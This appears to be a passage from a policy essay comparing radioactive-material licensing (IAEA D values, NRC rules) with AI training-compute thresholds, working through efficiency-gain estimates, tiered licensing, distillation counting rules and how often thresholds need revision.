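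Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), want regulators to focus on the developer as a whole rather than on each model's properties. Some of the risks they list, such as an insider sabotaging a company's safety systems, don't depend on a model's size. Before granting a specific license for radioactive material, the NRC similarly examines the applicant's staff, buildings and procedures as well as the amount it wants to hold. A regulator can combine the two approaches by using a quantity to decide which companies to examine, then examining much more than the quantity.

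### Cesium and compute after three years

Suppose a company has 1 TBq of cesium-137, exactly the Category 2 threshold. Cesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so after three years the company has

1 × (1/2)^(3/30) ≈ 0.93 TBq

The D value is still 0.1 TBq, so the A/D ratio has fallen from 10 to 9.3 and the source is now in Category 3 by its ratio. A D value changes only when someone revises the calculation, as happened for germanium-68 in 2005, even though the material was no more dangerous than before.

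Now suppose that a certain AI capability takes 10²⁵ operations today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after three years it takes

10²⁵ / g³

The result depends heavily on g. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell a little under threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about sixfold a year for models in general and ninefold for those at the frontier. The most recent overall estimate, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI in February 2026, has a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

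| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times (roughly the older estimate) | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ |

By Ho's best guess, a model that once needed enough compute to count as a systemic risk in the EU would need only 10²² operations. That is a tenth of the amount the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

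This is probably too pessimistic for small developers. Ho himself points out that a tenfold gain each year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost six years apart, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain it. He attributes much of the gain to better training data, some of which comes from other, stronger models. A developer can get that data only after somebody has trained the stronger model.

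Efficiency gains also depend on scale, so small developers benefit less. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, modern methods were about 6 times as efficient as old ones at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, a threshold that is right today would be 27 times too high after three years.

Meanwhile, training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise from 10²⁵ to about 1.3 × 10²⁷, while one meant to cover a fixed capability would have to fall to about 10²², so a single threshold can't do both.

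Radioactive sources and AI models also differ in how they leave a tier. A cobalt source that decays out of Category 1 has become less dangerous, but a model can drop out of the top ten without losing any of its capabilities.

### Trying to build a D value for compute

The IAEA derived its D values by choosing an injury, finding the dose that causes it, and calculating how much of each radionuclide would deliver that dose in a set of standard situations. Someone could try to derive a dangerous amount of training compute the same way.

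#### Choosing the harm

A regulator could define the harm as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon by people who could not have carried it out without the model. AI companies have already written similar definitions into their safety policies. This definition is workable, though less clear-cut than dead tissue in a hand, because the harm depends on what other people decide to do.

#### Finding the dangerous level of ability

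The next requirement is the equivalent of a dose, meaning the least help from a model that would make such an attack unacceptably likely. The IAEA could draw on medical records and animal experiments for its reference doses.

There is no such evidence for AI. The earlier example of working back from a risk limit to a capability threshold used invented figures because nobody has the real ones. Researchers can measure how much a model helps people with a harmless laboratory task, but they cannot observe how that translates into successful attacks.

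The evidence isn't enough to set a level. A committee could still choose one by judgment, as the IAEA did when it drew its lines at A/D ratios of 0.01 and 1,000. But the IAEA's scale already had one point fixed by injuries to real people. An AI committee would have to choose its fixed point by judgment as well.

#### Converting ability into operations

Suppose the committee chooses a level anyway and expresses it as a score, C\*, on a general scale of AI ability. There is at least a formula for the next part. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one scale and relates a model's score to its training compute. In simple form,

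C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how strongly the score depends on it, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The dangerous amount of compute would then be

F\* = e^((C\* − b) / k)

The paper's central estimates are that k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year. Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 to the score. If the committee's choice of C\* is off by 0.39, its compute threshold is off by a factor of ten. Better methods alone would raise a model's score by that much in about sixteen months.

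The value of k is very uncertain. The paper estimates it from families of models that share a training recipe, and across three families the implied yearly gain in efficiency ranges from none to fiftyfold. The scale also measures general ability, so a model could be better or worse at biology than its overall score suggests.

#### Taking the worst case

The IAEA based each material's thresholds on the lowest amount it calculated from a fixed list of exposure situations, such as carrying a source in a pocket for ten hours. People are unlikely to discover a new kind of exposure that makes the same amount of cesium a hundred times as harmful.

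An AI regulator could write a similar list of ways to use a model, such as one person asking questions, one person using it with laboratory software, and a thousand copies working together for a week. But developers keep finding better ways to use the same model, so the lowest figure on the list would last only until someone found another.

#### How uncertain the answer would be

Suppose, just for illustration, that the dangerous level of ability was exactly that of GPT-4 in 2023, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Three years later, Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year would put the threshold anywhere between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁰. The high figure is

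(50 / 2)³ = 15,625

times the low one, even though the example assumes away the hardest part. D values are uncertain too, but the IAEA could check them against real accidents. No such check exists for AI.

A capability threshold does not require converting ability into operations, so it avoids most of this uncertainty. Someone must still decide what level of ability is dangerous, and the evidence for that is equally weak. Companies that use capability thresholds have a better measure than FLOP, but they have not established where danger begins, as the D value did for radioactive sources.

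### What could carry over

Many of the rules for radioactive materials would still be useful without a D value, because they deal with ordinary regulatory problems such as evasion, small users and outdated numbers.

#### More than one tier

A single threshold either burdens too many developers or exempts too many. The IAEA instead uses five categories, and the EU has two levels for general-purpose AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed three tiers of AI license, the first for training models with more than 10²⁵ operations.

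A sensible system would use different measures for different tiers. Developers could register training runs above a fairly low compute threshold, which takes little effort. A higher compute threshold could rise with the frontier and trigger thorough testing. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute this way, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The strictest duties would depend on the test results.

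Three tiers are probably enough. The IAEA stopped at five to avoid false precision, and the data for AI are much worse.

#### Licensed makers and exempt users

Most people who use AI shouldn't need permission, just as most people with smoke detectors don't. The smoke detector exemption works because the maker has shown that the americium stays in its foil even if the owner is careless. A company that runs its model on its own computers can make a similar case, since it can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers.

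The case is much harder to make for a model that people can download, because they can remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars. Such a model is more like loose americium, and its developer should have to show that it is safe without them. The EU already assesses models this way when deciding whether they pose systemic risk.

The NRC allows the maker of a detector about one serious failure a year for every 10,000 units, which is reasonable when each failure affects a few people. At that rate, 10,000 people a year would get past the safeguards of an AI service with 100 million users, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI rule would therefore have to limit the total number of failures as well as the rate.

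#### Rules on adding things together

AI developers could avoid a compute threshold by splitting the computing for one model across companies or locations, just as users of radioactive sources could avoid a threshold by splitting up their sources if the NRC had no rules on counting them together. The natural unit for AI is the model, so a rule should count all the computing that went into it, regardless of who owned the chips or where they were.

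Compute thresholds need a separate rule for distilled models. In an early case that Epoch describes, the language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger BERT model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own compute would greatly understate its abilities. Adding BERT's compute gives a total of 1.03 times BERT's, which is a much better indication of what DistilBERT could do. But the same method would greatly overstate the abilities of a tiny model that learned a little from a huge one. The fairest solution might be to presume that the small model belongs in the large one's tier, and let the developer use tests to show that it doesn't.

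#### A ratio, adjusted for use

An AI regulator can't calculate A/D, but it could calculate how large a model is compared with the frontier:

R = C / F₁₀

where C is the model's training compute and F₁₀ is that of the tenth-largest model. If F₁₀ were 2 × 10²⁶, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would have a ratio of 3.8 × 10²⁵ / 2 × 10²⁶ = 0.19. The ratio would keep up with the frontier automatically. The regulator would need confidential reports to calculate it, because leading developers no longer publish enough.

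R measures how advanced a model is, not how dangerous, so the adjustment for use would matter more than it does for radioactive sources. Davidson and colleagues found that additions such as tools and better instructions often improve a model as much as five times the training compute would. Allowing for such additions would raise the Llama model's ratio to 0.95, almost level with the tenth-largest. A regulator might also move a model to a higher tier if its developer trained it on biological data, as the Biden administration did by setting a lower threshold for such models. It might move a model to a lower tier if the model can do only one narrow task.

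The IAEA publishes both the category calculated from the ratio and the category it recommends, so anyone can see where judgment changed the category. An AI regulator should do the same, especially because developers will lobby over the adjustments.

#### Revision on a schedule

The IAEA's policy is to review its safety standards five years after publication, which is soon enough for cesium. But an AI compute threshold would be off by a factor of 243 after five years if efficiency tripled each year, and by a factor of 100,000 if it rose tenfold each year.

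The right interval depends on how much error a regulator will accept. If m is the largest acceptable error and g is the yearly gain, the time between reviews is

t = ln m / ln g

To keep the error below a factor of ten, about as accurate as a D value, a regulator would have to review the threshold every 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or every year if efficiency improves tenfold each year. California's yearly review is therefore about right. The EU AI Act lets the Commission decide when to review.

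Lowering a threshold can also make it harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that took 10,000 top-end chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later, so regulators would have to monitor more and smaller clusters to catch it. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if algorithms keep improving, for instance once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A review should therefore also consider whether compute is still worth measuring as a way to catch dangerous models.
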